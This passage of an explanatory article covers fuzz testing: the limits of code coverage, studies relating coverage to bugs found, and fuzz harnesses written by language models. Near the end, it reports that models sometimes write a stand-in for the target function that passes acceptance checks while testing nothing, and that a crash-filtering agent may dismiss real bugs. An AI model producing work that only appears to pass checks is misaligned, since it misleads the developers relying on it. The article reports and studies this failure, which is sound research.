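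The full study, *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing* (2025), compares these tools on all seven programs. The tools designed to make local changes consistently reduced the havoc effect, and some achieved significantly higher coverage than Zest, but they had substantial computing overhead. Destructive mutations also still helped find inputs that reached new code. The paradox in the title is that mutations that destroy an input's structure can lose earlier progress but also produce inputs that small changes would be slow to reach, so a fuzzer probably needs both kinds. These results concern coverage, and a tool that covers more code doesn't necessarily find more bugs.

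### When guidance is worth its cost

Instrumentation and bookkeeping slow down every test, so in a fixed amount of time, guidance helps only if it raises the average chance that a test finds a bug by a larger factor than it reduces the number of tests. On the register machine, the Crowbar-style fuzzer ran 96 tests per second and random testing with derived generators ran 3,907. Each of the fuzzer's tests would have had to be about 41 times as likely to find a bug to match random testing. Much of the instrumentation was unnecessary, because it covered QuickChick's own code for generating, shrinking and printing inputs. FuzzChick instruments only the property and the program, and it ran faster than random testing on the register machine, apparently because mutating a complicated state takes less time than generating a new one.

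Coverage guidance also needs enough tests to build on earlier discoveries. In the header example, a fuzzer that always works on its newest input has only a 9% chance of finding the first correct byte in 100 tests, and about a one in 300,000 chance of reaching the crash. That is over a hundred times better than blind search, but both methods would almost certainly miss the crash. With 20,000 tests, the fuzzer is almost certain to find it, while blind search still has practically no chance.

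Hypothesis once had coverage guidance, but its developers deprecated the feature in 2018. In the release note, which stevana quotes, they called it "brittle" and not worth using. Hypothesis runs 100 tests per property by default, so coverage guidance would rarely have had time to make much progress. Testers can still connect Hypothesis to an external fuzzer for longer runs. One such tool, HypoFuzz, divides its time among all the properties in a project, whereas traditional fuzzers usually work on one program at a time.

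If each test is slow to set up, even a long run may contain too few tests for coverage guidance to work. The paper on BigFuzz, a fuzzer for programs that process large datasets, reports that a naive fuzzer would spend 98% of its time preparing the test environment. Coverage would also be a poor guide, because most of the code that runs belongs to the underlying framework, such as Apache Spark, rather than the program under test. BigFuzz replaces the framework with a simpler model, which made fuzzing at least 78 times faster.

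Coverage guidance adds less when the generator is already good. For search trees, the five-line `gen_bst` produces valid trees without feedback and is easier to write than a fuzzing setup. For the register machine, a comparable generator took about 650 lines and a detailed understanding of the machine's rules. A team that can't spend months on such a generator may prefer to run FuzzChick for a few hours, even though it will probably miss some of the bugs.

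## What code coverage does and does not show

Coverage guides fuzzers and is also a common measure of how thorough tests have been. Low coverage clearly shows that the tests were incomplete, but high coverage is much harder to interpret because it measures which code ran, not the values it ran with.

### Reaching, triggering and noticing a bug

To expose a bug, an input must reach the faulty code and put the program in a wrong state, for instance by giving a variable the wrong value. That state must then cause a failure that the oracle detects. Coverage records only whether an input reached the code.

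Suppose a theatre numbers its groups of visitors and stores, for every seat, the number of the group sitting there. The number 255 marks a free seat:

```python
FREE = 255                        # stored for an empty seat

def next_to_own_group(neighbour, group):
    return neighbour == group     # neighbour: number stored for the next seat
```

A single call executes every line of the function. The answer is right for groups 0 to 254, but if the theatre adds a group numbered 255, the function treats every free seat as part of that group.

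If a generator draws the group number evenly from 0 to 255, and half of the neighbouring seats are free, every test reaches the faulty line but only 1 in 512 gets a wrong answer. A crash detector would miss even those, because a wrong `True` doesn't crash anything. The property that nobody in a free seat belongs to a group would catch them all. The failure probability is a product:

*p* = P(reach) × P(wrong state, given reach) × P(visible failure, given wrong state).

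With the property as the oracle, *p* is 1 × 1/512 × 1, so 100 tests find the bug about 18% of the time. With only a crash detector, *p* is 0. In both cases, coverage is 100% after the first test, which shows that the first factor is above zero but gives no information about the other two.

Some benchmarks measure separately whether an input reaches a bug and whether it meets the condition that triggers it. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Magma, a collection of 138 known bugs that its developers put back into recent versions of nine programs. A check next to each bug records whether each event occurred.

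Some kinds of bugs produce wrong states that are easier to detect than others. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 13 fuzzers on over 100 vulnerabilities planted in C and C++ programs. The fuzzers were good at finding memory corruption and resource errors but less effective at finding numerical errors. One likely reason is that sanitizers detect many memory errors, while a wrong number often looks as valid as a correct one.

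### The FFmpeg flaw

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to encode and decode video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had executed the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg thanked the company for working patches.

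The cause, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, resembles that of the theatre bug. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. In this table, 65,535 means that the block belongs to no slice. But FFmpeg set no upper limit on slice numbers, so in a frame with enough slices, one real slice gets the number 65,535. The decoder then mistakes a nonexistent neighbouring block for part of that slice and writes outside the memory it should use.

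The bad write crashes the program, so a fuzzer would have detected it. Tests had reached the line but never produced the wrong state, because real videos have only a few slices per frame. The double use of the number dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the vulnerability critical because they think it would be hard to exploit.

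Coverage feedback probably helped very little here. AFL's highest range for branch counts starts at 128, so it treats 10,000 iterations of a loop the same as 200. Adding slices to a frame soon stops registering as new coverage. AFL++ also favors small inputs, which makes it less likely to produce frames with tens of thousands of slices.

The figure of five million counts how many times a line ran, not how many inputs were tested, and the announcement doesn't give the number of inputs. A line that runs once for each 16-by-16 block runs 8,160 times in a high-definition frame, so about 600 frames would reach five million. Even five million separate inputs would be a weak test for this bug if they all came from ordinary videos with a few changes.

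In Anthropic's setup, the model reads the code, guesses where a vulnerability might be and runs the program to check, so it didn't have to produce the rare frame by chance. According to Carlini and colleagues, several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also found other vulnerabilities.

### Code that no harness reached

Other bugs survive years of fuzzing because the fuzzer never runs the faulty code. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* examines three projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that regularly fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects.

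The first is GStreamer, the default multimedia framework of the GNOME desktop. OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed it for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, the cryptography library OpenSSL has 139 harnesses, and coverage of the compression library bzip2 is 93%. GitHub doesn't say where each of the 29 bugs was, but the tests never executed about four-fifths of the code, so they probably never reached most of the bugs.

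Poppler, a library for reading PDF files, had 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. GitHub's researchers nevertheless found a way to take over a computer when its user opens a malicious file in Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler. The flaw was in DjVuLibre, which Evince also installs by default to read an older document format. The OSS-Fuzz build didn't include DjVuLibre, so no input could reach the bug, and Poppler's coverage figure didn't reflect this gap. The researchers also infer that other libraries Poppler depends on, such as libpng, lacked instrumentation, so the fuzzer could run their code but got no feedback when an input reached a new part of it.

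People were still reporting new vulnerabilities in Exiv2, which reads and writes the metadata in image files, after it had been in OSS-Fuzz for more than three years. GitHub says this is because researchers concentrate on decoders, the most obvious target for a malicious file, and neglect encoders. But programs that convert files or make thumbnails run encoders too. These bugs were probably also in code that the tests never reached, although GitHub gives no coverage figures for the encoders.

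Some projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz don't get fuzzed because their build fails. Shirai and colleagues cite a study that found build failures in about 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz projects.

GitHub also describes two bugs that fuzzers would be very unlikely to trigger even after reaching the buggy code. Poppler used a 32-bit counter for the number of references to an object. After 2<sup>32</sup> increments, the counter returns to 0, and the program may free memory that is still in use. Demonstrating this took 12 hours, while fuzzers typically allow each input 1 to 10 milliseconds. The other bug, an integer overflow in the XML library libxml2, requires an input larger than 2 GB, but AFL limits inputs to 1 MB. With these limits, *p* is 0 for both bugs, no matter how much of the code the fuzzer covers.

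| Bug | What the tests lacked | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| GStreamer, most of the 29 | probably reach | harnesses for the other 81% of the code |
| DjVuLibre | reach | adding the library to the fuzzed build |
| Exiv2 encoders | probably reach | harnesses that write files |
| FFmpeg slices | wrong state | a frame with an extreme number of slices |
| Poppler reference counter | wrong state | a run of many hours |
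| libxml2 overflow | wrong state | an input larger than 2 GB |

More harnesses would help with the first three bugs but not with the last three, which need different inputs or limits. (A later section discusses harnesses that language models write for unreached code.)

### Feedback about values and order

A fuzzer can also record more than which branches ran. GitHub gives the example of a web server function that a fuzzer executed 1,910 times without finding a division by zero. The error occurs only if the client-controlled field `padding` is exactly 4,312. If the fuzzer chose this field's value uniformly at random from 65,536 possibilities, 1,910 tests would have about a 3% chance of finding the error.

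GitHub's remedy, *value coverage*, divides the possible values of a variable into ranges and treats each new range as new coverage. Suppose each range covers 256 values. The fuzzer then saves an input whose padding is between 4,096 and 4,351. A random change to the lower byte of that padding has a 1 in 256 chance of reaching 4,312. Logging comparisons wouldn't help, because the program never compares the padding with anything. Some compilers can also log the values used in divisions, which would help here.

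Applying value coverage to every variable can flood the corpus with inputs. GitHub therefore recommends it only for variables that the input controls and that are used in risky operations. The tester has to choose these variables, so the method works best when they already suspect roughly where the bug is.

Ordinary branch coverage also doesn't record the order in which code runs. If a program applies several plugins to shared data, different orders can produce very different states while executing the same branches. AFL++ can record each location together with the few that came before it, so a new order counts as new coverage. One author on GitHub recommends, based on experience with many projects, reaching more than 90% ordinary coverage before trying other methods, but doesn't report an experiment on how many more bugs this finds.

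### Does higher coverage predict more bugs found?

Tests that cover more code may find more bugs, even if coverage can't rule bugs out. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) reviews several attempts to measure this. In one, Inozemtseva and Holmes planted bugs in programs and ran test suites that developers had written. Coverage correlated moderately to strongly with the number of bugs a suite found, but only weakly among suites of the same size. This suggests that the overall correlation partly reflects suite size, since larger suites usually cover more code and find more bugs.

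Other researchers dispute this. Gopinath and colleagues found a strong correlation between coverage and bug detection for suites written by developers, and suite size made little difference. Chen and colleagues objected to how Inozemtseva and Holmes grouped suites by size. Grouping can weaken a correlation because suites of the same size tend to differ less in coverage. Chen and colleagues found a very strong correlation in their own experiments. Most of these studies used planted bugs, which may be easier or harder to trigger than real ones.

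In a study of random testing on real bugs by Wei and colleagues, more than half of the bugs turned up in the last two-thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. Most of those later bugs were probably in code that earlier tests had already executed.

In a 2018 study of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, Klees and colleagues cautioned against relying on coverage alone, partly because of Inozemtseva and Holmes's result. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies*, a set of slides about the study, the main experiment compared AFL with a newer version, AFLFast, on five programs. The researchers ran each fuzzer about 30 times for 24 hours and varied the starting inputs. Two closely related fuzzers and five programs are too few to show how coverage relates to bug finding in general.

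Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman ran a much larger experiment, with 10 fuzzers on 24 programs. They ran each fuzzer on each program 20 times, for 23 hours each time, which took about 13 years of processor time. They sorted the 341,595 bug reports automatically into 409 groups and then by hand into 235 distinct bugs, none of which they had planted. In seven of the programs, no fuzzer found any bugs.

The average correlation between branches covered and bugs found was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. But it compares totals from different moments in the same campaigns, and neither total can fall during a campaign. A high correlation is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that the fuzzer that covers the most branches finds the most bugs.

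To test that, Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs found. The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.5. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs on 10% to 20% of programs.

Some of the agreement on 80% to 90% of programs would occur by chance. If two unrelated measures each ranked the same fuzzer higher on 85% of programs, they would agree on 0.85<sup>2</sup> + 0.15<sup>2</sup>, or 74.5%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For 89% agreement, kappa is (0.89 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.57. Böhme and colleagues report 0.53 for the average pair at the 5% significance level. They recommend reporting both coverage and bugs.

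### Noise in bug counts

Four years later, Böhme co-wrote a partial reply to his own study with Madadi and other colleagues. The team suspected that the rankings disagreed because bug counts are noisy. They reused most of the 2022 data, which came from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, and ran a similar experiment with Magma. They then repeatedly split the test programs randomly in half, ranked the fuzzers on each half and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

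| First half ranked by | Second half ranked by | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| coverage | coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| bugs | bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| coverage | bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, fuzzers' coverage on one half of the programs predicted their ranking by bugs found on the other half better than their bug counts did. On Magma, coverage and bug counts predicted the ranking about equally well. Many programs contain only a few bugs that fuzzers find, and a fuzzer that does well on one program may do badly on another. With a single FuzzBench program in each half, the correlation between the two bug rankings was only 0.07.

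A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without noise. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For Magma, this gives 0.61/√(0.78 × 0.60), or about 0.9. For FuzzBench, it gives more than 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, so the correction is only rough here. Still, it suggests that noise caused much of the disagreement in the 2022 study.

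Coverage is therefore a reasonable way to choose between fuzzers, especially when there are few known bugs to count. The same choice may not suit every project, since *Fuzzing* (2022) found that rankings depend on program size and on how much code the starting corpus already covers. A ranking can also be correct even if every fuzzer in it misses the FFmpeg bug, so it doesn't show how many bugs remain.

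### What a plateau means

Most fuzzing campaigns eventually reach a plateau, where coverage hardly rises. This can happen because the fuzzer has covered everything the harness can reach, or because it can't get past some check. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that attributed 61.7% of the obstacles behind plateaus to the design of the harness. For example, if a harness always calls a function with the same option, no input will reach the code for the other options.

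A plateau also doesn't mean the fuzzer has stopped finding bugs. Shirai and colleagues studied about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions from 878 projects, each fuzzed for at least a year. By default, a session runs once a day for about 10 minutes. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of the projects in their first session and in 20% in their second. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed around a median of 2.19%. At that rate, daily sessions on a project would find a bug about eight times a year.

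Many of the later discoveries behind this steady rate may be new bugs rather than old ones that the fuzzer had missed, because the projects kept changing. An earlier study of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs traced 77% of them to recent code changes. The steady rate therefore doesn't show that fuzzing an unchanged program keeps finding bugs.

Changes to the code also make coverage percentages hard to compare over time. In the cryptography library Mbed TLS, the number of executed lines stayed nearly constant while the program grew, so coverage fell steadily. Across all projects, median coverage rose almost continuously with the number of sessions (correlation 0.96), but the median correlation within individual projects was just 0.006. Part of the overall rise may come from changes in which projects are being compared, because fewer of them have thousands of sessions.

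Shirai and colleagues also compared coverage changes in sessions that found a bug with those in sessions that didn't. The last column below combines their figures with the 2.19% rate to estimate how often sessions with each kind of coverage change find a bug.

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Other sessions | Estimated chance of a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 51.6% | 20.6% | 5.3% |
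| No change | 20.5% | 61.0% | 0.7% |
| Decrease | 27.9% | 18.4% | 3.3% |

Sessions with rising coverage were about seven times as likely to find a bug as those with no change. But a fifth of the sessions that found a bug had no change in coverage. The link between coverage and bugs may not be causal, because new code can change coverage and introduce bugs at the same time. That would also explain why coverage fell in so many of the sessions that found bugs. The comparison uses the 5,465 bug reports, out of 49,470, that the researchers could match to a coverage report for exactly the same version of the code.

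### Estimating the chance of something new

A tester who is deciding whether to continue would like to know how likely the next input is to show something new. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers this using the behaviours that have occurred exactly once. A behaviour could be, for example, the path that an input takes through the program. If *n* inputs have produced *f*<sub>1</sub> behaviours that occurred only once, the estimated probability that the next input produces a new one is

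*f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

Suppose 10,000 inputs take 40 paths, and 5 of these paths occur only once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, so finding a new path should take about 2,000 more inputs. If 200 paths had occurred only once, the estimate would be 2%, and stopping would make little sense.

To see why this works, we can pick one of the *n* inputs at random and set it aside. The probability that no other input took its path is *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. If the inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, the input set aside is as likely to take a new path as a fresh input run after the other *n* − 1. The estimate is therefore correct on average for a run of *n* − 1 inputs, and one more input makes little difference.

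The tester can also count each distinct crash as a behaviour. The estimate then covers the chance of a new bug as well as a new path, and it still works after the run has found some bugs. But it is an average, not an upper limit. In the theatre example, two passing tests take the same path, so *f*<sub>1</sub> and the estimate are both 0, although *p* is 1/512. For a clean run of independent tests, the 3/*n* bound gives an upper limit on *p*.

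Coverage-guided fuzzing breaks the assumption that all inputs come from the same distribution. In the header example from the previous section, once the fuzzer finds `bAAA` and starts mutating it, most new inputs keep the *b* and take the same path. After a few of these, no path has occurred only once, so the estimate drops to 0, even though the next input still has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the second byte right. The fuzzer makes each rare behaviour it finds common, which removes the evidence of rare behaviours from the count. This distortion is called *adaptive bias*.

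Newer estimators are designed to correct for adaptive bias. According to Shirai and colleagues, Böhme and colleagues showed that existing methods substantially underestimate a fuzzing campaign's *residual risk*, the risk from bugs it hasn't found, and proposed a more realistic estimate. Liyanage and colleagues accounted for adaptive bias when predicting how fast a fuzzer will find new coverage, and reduced the error by up to a factor of ten. Their predictions of the time needed to reach a given coverage were 35% to 77% more accurate on average.

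A tester can also avoid adaptive bias by freezing the corpus, drawing many inputs from it in a fixed way, and applying the ordinary estimate to them, but the result holds only for the frozen fuzzer. For example, if the frozen corpus contains only `AAAA`, the estimate doesn't account for a crash that an unfrozen fuzzer would reach in four steps.

All these estimates also depend on what counts as a behaviour. If the tester counts only branches, a low estimate means the fuzzer will rarely reach new branches. Untried values in branches the fuzzer has already reached, such as an extreme number of slices, don't affect the estimate until one causes a crash.

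### The rising cost of each further bug

In 2020, Böhme and Falk reported that finding each additional bug in a fixed time takes exponentially more computing power. This can happen if, for example, each bug is half as likely to appear as the one before. A bug that each test has probability *p* of triggering takes about 1/*p* tests to find on average. If the most common bug has *p* = 1/1,000, it takes about 1,000 tests to find, the next takes about 2,000, and the one after that about 4,000.

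| Bug | Average number of tests to find it | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 10th | 512,000 | 9 minutes |
| 20th | 524 million | 6 days |
| 30th | 537 billion | 17 years |

Doubling the number of machines lets a tester find the same bugs in half the time, but only about one more bug in the same time. The model requires independent tests and failure probabilities spread over many orders of magnitude. If 30 bugs all had *p* = 1/1,000, a fuzzer would find nearly all of them within a few thousand tests. Coverage seems to follow a similar pattern. Shirai and colleagues cite a study of 32 C programs in which branch coverage grew in proportion to the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the running time added about the same number of branches.

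Common bugs can slow the search for rare ones further. The Shape of Code (2023), a blog on software engineering research, discusses an experiment in which eight fuzzers found 77 distinct bugs in the image library JasPer. Seven of the fuzzers ran more than 1,500 times each and repeatedly hit some of the same bugs. Many fuzzers end a run when the program crashes, so an unfixed common bug can cut short runs that might have found a rare one.

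When each new bug takes twice as many tests to find as the last, changing the inputs can be much cheaper than buying more machines. In the theatre example, a generator that picks group 255 in a tenth of all tests raises *p* from 1/512 to 1/20. For finding this bug, that is equivalent to running about 26 times as many tests. Coverage is 100% both before and after the change.

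## Fuzz harnesses written by language models

The harness limits which bugs a fuzzer can find. The one shown earlier calls only `insert`, so if the search-tree library also has a `delete` function, a bug in `delete` has a *p* of 0. A harness can also miss bugs in functions it does call. For example, if it always deletes just one key, it can't reveal a bug that appears only on the second deletion.

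Writing a good harness takes time and detailed knowledge of the project. Google pays up to $15,000 for harnesses that cover half of a project's code (*FalseCrashReducer*, Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Even so, *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) found that only about a third of the OSS-Fuzz projects it studied had more than 50% coverage. A language model can write a harness for about a dollar, which makes it practical to try thousands of functions that nobody has fuzzed. But it is hard to know whether such a harness tests anything, and whether its crashes reveal real bugs.

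### How harnesses age

A harness can lose coverage when the project around it changes. Görz and colleagues collected data on 510 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz from 2016 to 2024. They analysed the 342 projects with enough data and followed the coverage of each of their 9,609 harness versions until the next update.

Coverage barely fell on average, but about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points within six months of their last update, and this share grew with time. The averages exclude harnesses that had stopped building. Across the 342 projects, 18% of daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds.

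Partial build failures are harder to notice. In late 2022, the OpenSSL library stopped building in the fuzzing setup for curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet. Some of curl's harnesses still built, so the overall build didn't stop. Fuzzing was largely ineffective for about a year, and according to a 2024 security review, curl's developers hadn't noticed.

Görz and colleagues examined 322 cases by hand, most of them coverage drops of at least 5%:

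| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Errors in measuring coverage, or a very small corpus | 158 |
| Changes to the project or its harnesses | 71 |
| Outside libraries included in the coverage figure | 47 |
| Some harnesses no longer built | 27 |
| Other or unclear | 19 |

Nearly two-thirds of these cases were mainly about the measurement, although a very small corpus can also mean that the fuzzer is making no progress. Among the 71 changes, the most common problem was that the harnesses didn't reach new features. In 12 cases, someone made a mistake while updating a harness.

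Updating a harness hardly changed coverage in the following week, but the number of bugs found per changed line of code rose significantly. Projects that made more harness updates per changed line also found more bugs per changed line (correlation 0.65). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because dividing both counts by the number of changed lines can create a correlation by itself.

### How OSS-Fuzz-Gen writes a harness

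In August 2023, Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) announced that the OSS-Fuzz team was using language models to write harnesses. The team released its framework, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, in January 2024. It now divides the work among several agents, each of which is a language model with its own instructions and tools. Amusuo and colleagues, a team from Purdue University and Google, describe the design, which works roughly as follows:

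1. Choose a function that the project's existing harnesses cover poorly or not at all.
2. Collect context, such as the function's source code, the types it uses, the places that call it and any existing tests.
3. Ask the model to write a harness for the function.
4. Compile the harness. If this fails, send the model the error messages and ask for a correction.
5. Run the harness, for five minutes in Amusuo and colleagues' experiments.
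6. Measure which lines it executed, and how many of them the existing harnesses had missed. One agent reads the coverage report and suggests improvements.
7. If the program crashed, have another agent examine the crash with a debugger and decide whether the program or the harness was at fault.
8. Revise the harness and repeat, until it finds a genuine bug, its coverage stops rising or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

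The choice of target function largely determines what can go wrong later. Many OSS-Fuzz projects already have harnesses for their public functions, so the poorly covered functions tend to lie deep inside the program. A harness that calls such a function directly can reach code that a fuzzer would rarely reach from outside, but it also skips every check that the function's normal callers perform.

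### Results from 2024 to 2026

In a January 2024 experiment, OSS-Fuzz-Gen was run on more than 1,300 functions from 297 projects. It produced harnesses that compiled and added coverage for 160 of the projects. The largest gain was in the XML parser tinyxml2. According to a copy of OSS-Fuzz-Gen's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, the new harnesses covered an extra 29.84% of all the lines the project compiles.

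By November 2024, Google had reported coverage gains in 272 projects, with more than 370,000 newly covered lines. It had also found 26 new vulnerabilities in these projects, which OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One, in OpenSSL, was probably two decades old. Google believes that none of the existing human-written harnesses could have found it, which would make its *p* 0 under those harnesses. Another was in a function of the JSON library cJSON that already had a human-written harness, so the new harness must have exposed the bug by using the function differently. Google did not say how many false crashes its staff had to reject to find the 26 vulnerabilities.

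Coverage figures vary greatly depending on what they are measured against. Google's largest gain was about 7,000% relative to the lines already covered, in a project that went from 77 covered lines to 5,434. The generated harnesses in Amusuo and colleagues' study covered 8.4% of the whole project on average, although they reached 98% in some projects.

By 2026, OSS-Fuzz-Gen had become an established baseline for newer systems. In July, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) credited model-written harnesses with increasing OSS-Fuzz's coverage and finding vulnerabilities in critical software. It also pointed out that each discovery makes more work for maintainers, who have to fix the bug and keep the harnesses running. It announced automated patches as the next step.

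Language models can also look for bugs by reading code, as Claude did with FFmpeg, but so far this hasn't made fuzzing redundant. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the model-based tool found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, but only about a quarter of the bugs were found by both tools.

### False crashes and hidden bugs

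Suppose `delete` has a rule that its key must already be in the tree, and that it raises an error otherwise. Every caller in the program checks this first. A harness that builds a tree and then deletes one key could choose the key in several ways:

| Key to delete | Effect |
|---|---|
| any byte from the fuzzer | crashes whenever the key is absent |
| the smallest key in the tree | never removes a key that has two subtrees |
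| a key from the tree, chosen by a byte | can remove any key, and only keys that are present |

A harness that uses any byte produces *false crashes*, which the harness causes by misusing the code in ways no real caller could. A harness that deletes only the smallest key is too cautious. The smallest key never has a left subtree, so this harness can never trigger a bug in removing a key with two subtrees (*p* = 0). In the terms used earlier for generators, the first harness is unsound and the second is incomplete.

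Amusuo and colleagues give a real example of a careless harness written by a model. The function `crxDecodePlane` in the photo library LibRaw takes a pointer to a structure that describes an image, and it follows the pointers inside that structure without checking them. The harness filled a block of memory with random bytes and passed that instead. The function then read from meaningless addresses and crashed, but this doesn't show how it handles real photos.

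Programmers write preconditions to state which inputs are valid, but the rules for calling an internal function are often implied only by how its callers use it, and people can disagree about them. In another of Amusuo and colleagues' cases, a function called `GetRoot` reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking its length, so a one-byte buffer makes it read outside the buffer. The project's own command-line tool always runs a verifier first, which rejects any buffer shorter than three bytes, so an agent classified the crash as false. But `GetRoot` is part of a library, and another program that calls it without the verifier could still crash.

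### Reducing false crashes in OSS-Fuzz-Gen

FalseCrashReducer adds two agents to OSS-Fuzz-Gen, one to prevent false crashes and one to filter them out. Amusuo and colleagues tested them on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, with ten attempts per function and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. Without the new agents, the harnesses caused 5,080 crashes, and OSS-Fuzz-Gen classified 3,583 of these (71%) as false.

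The preventive agent reads the function and its callers before a harness is written, and writes rules for calling the function correctly. For `crxDecodePlane`, the rules included calling a particular setup function first and keeping the plane number below the number of planes in the image. With such rules in the prompt, crashes fell by only about 5%, from 5,080 to 4,835, and coverage stayed nearly the same.

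The researchers examined 20 of the remaining crashes to see why there were still so many. Sixteen occurred in functions that the agent hadn't analysed, usually because the harness also called other functions. In one case, the agent that reads coverage reports had suggested a change that broke a rule. The share of harnesses that followed all their rules rose from 39% to 63%, but Gemini both wrote the rules and judged whether the harnesses followed them, and people checked its judgement on only five functions.

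For each crash that OSS-Fuzz-Gen attributes to the program, the filtering agent works back through the callers to decide whether any input from outside could cause the same crash. It dismissed 1,696 of 2,785 such crashes (61%), which would save reviewers a lot of work if the dismissals were right.

The evidence on that point is mixed. When Amusuo and colleagues read 20 of the agent's analyses, they considered only 10 reliable. They also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes. It reached the same verdict all three times for 137 of them, and 130 of those verdicts were "false crash". They treat this consistency as a sign of accuracy, but an agent that dismissed every crash would also be consistent, and it would hide every bug. They don't report how many of the 1,696 dismissed crashes were real.

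When the agent's verdicts varied, it had often made different assumptions about the function's contract. In one run, it considered a crash possible because a user could set a certain variable to zero, while in another it assumed no user would. A shorter prompt for the same task also changed the result in 60% of cases.

### Harnesses that never run the function

A harness can also fail quietly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, describe the tests that most systems use to accept a harness after it compiles. It must call the target function, run for 30 to 60 seconds without crashing and increase coverage. A model that can't work out how to use the real function may write a substitute with the same name. In Python, the result could look like this:

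```python
def insert(tree, key):        # a substitute, not the library's insert
    return (tree, key, None)

def harness(data):
    tree = None
    for byte in data:
        tree = insert(tree, byte)
```

The harness never runs the library's function, so *p* is 0 for every bug in that function. It still contains a call to `insert` and doesn't crash on ordinary inputs, and its coverage can rise if the tool counts lines in the harness itself.

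Yang and colleagues tested four models on 85 functions from 29 C projects. With little beyond the function's declaration in the prompt, 24 of DeepSeek V3.2's 61 accepted harnesses contained a substitute for the target function, as did 10 of GPT-5-Mini's 56. Adding header files and examples of how the project calls the function reduced this to 5 of 70 for GPT-5-Mini and 0 of 64 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but DeepSeek still had 23 of 70. A simple check for whether the harness defines a function with the target's name catches these substitutes. Having the model try again after a failed check raised GPT-5-Mini's number of genuine harnesses from 46 to 49 with the minimal prompt.

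HarnessAgent, which Yang and colleagues first released in December 2025, includes this check. It also lets the model look up definitions, callers and header files as it works, and it separates mistakes in the harness from problems in the project's build. They tested it with GPT-5-Mini on 243 functions, one per project. Within three attempts, it produced an accepted harness for 202 (83%), compared with 133 (55%) for OSS-Fuzz-Gen.

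Each accepted harness then ran for an hour, and coverage counted only while the target function was running, so setup code couldn't inflate the result. In 75.0% of cases, the harness reached the target and increased its coverage. In 12.5%, it never reached the target, though it had passed every acceptance test. The others reached it without covering anything new, or crashed because of their own bugs. If these percentages refer to the 202 accepted harnesses, HarnessAgent produced a useful harness for about 62% of the functions it tried.

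In a second experiment, HarnessAgent wrote 1,854 harnesses for 11 widely used libraries. The harnesses exposed 15 new vulnerabilities and produced 43 false reports, so a reviewer would have to examine about four reports for each real vulnerability. The ratio varied widely between libraries, and in libpcap, which captures network traffic, all nine reports were false. Both experiments used a small model, and a stronger one might have made fewer mistakes.

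### Defining a correct harness

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, tried to define what a harness must do before anyone looks at its crashes. Their four principles are:

- The harness has no bugs of its own.
- It uses the library correctly, for example by calling functions in the right order and checking their results.
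- It reaches the target through public functions, so that an outside caller could cause the same crash.
- The functions it calls lead to the code it is meant to test, and that code contains operations that could cause memory errors.

Fuzzers such as libFuzzer run many inputs in one process. Under the first principle, if the library calls for each input cause no error when repeated alone in a fresh process, the harness must also run the whole series without an error. A harness that saves every tree in a list and never clears the list would violate this principle, because it would eventually run out of memory even if `insert` worked perfectly. The definition is too broad in one respect, because a harness also violates it when the library damages its own data between calls. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their practical checks, which partly rely on a model's judgement, only approximate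 the definitions.

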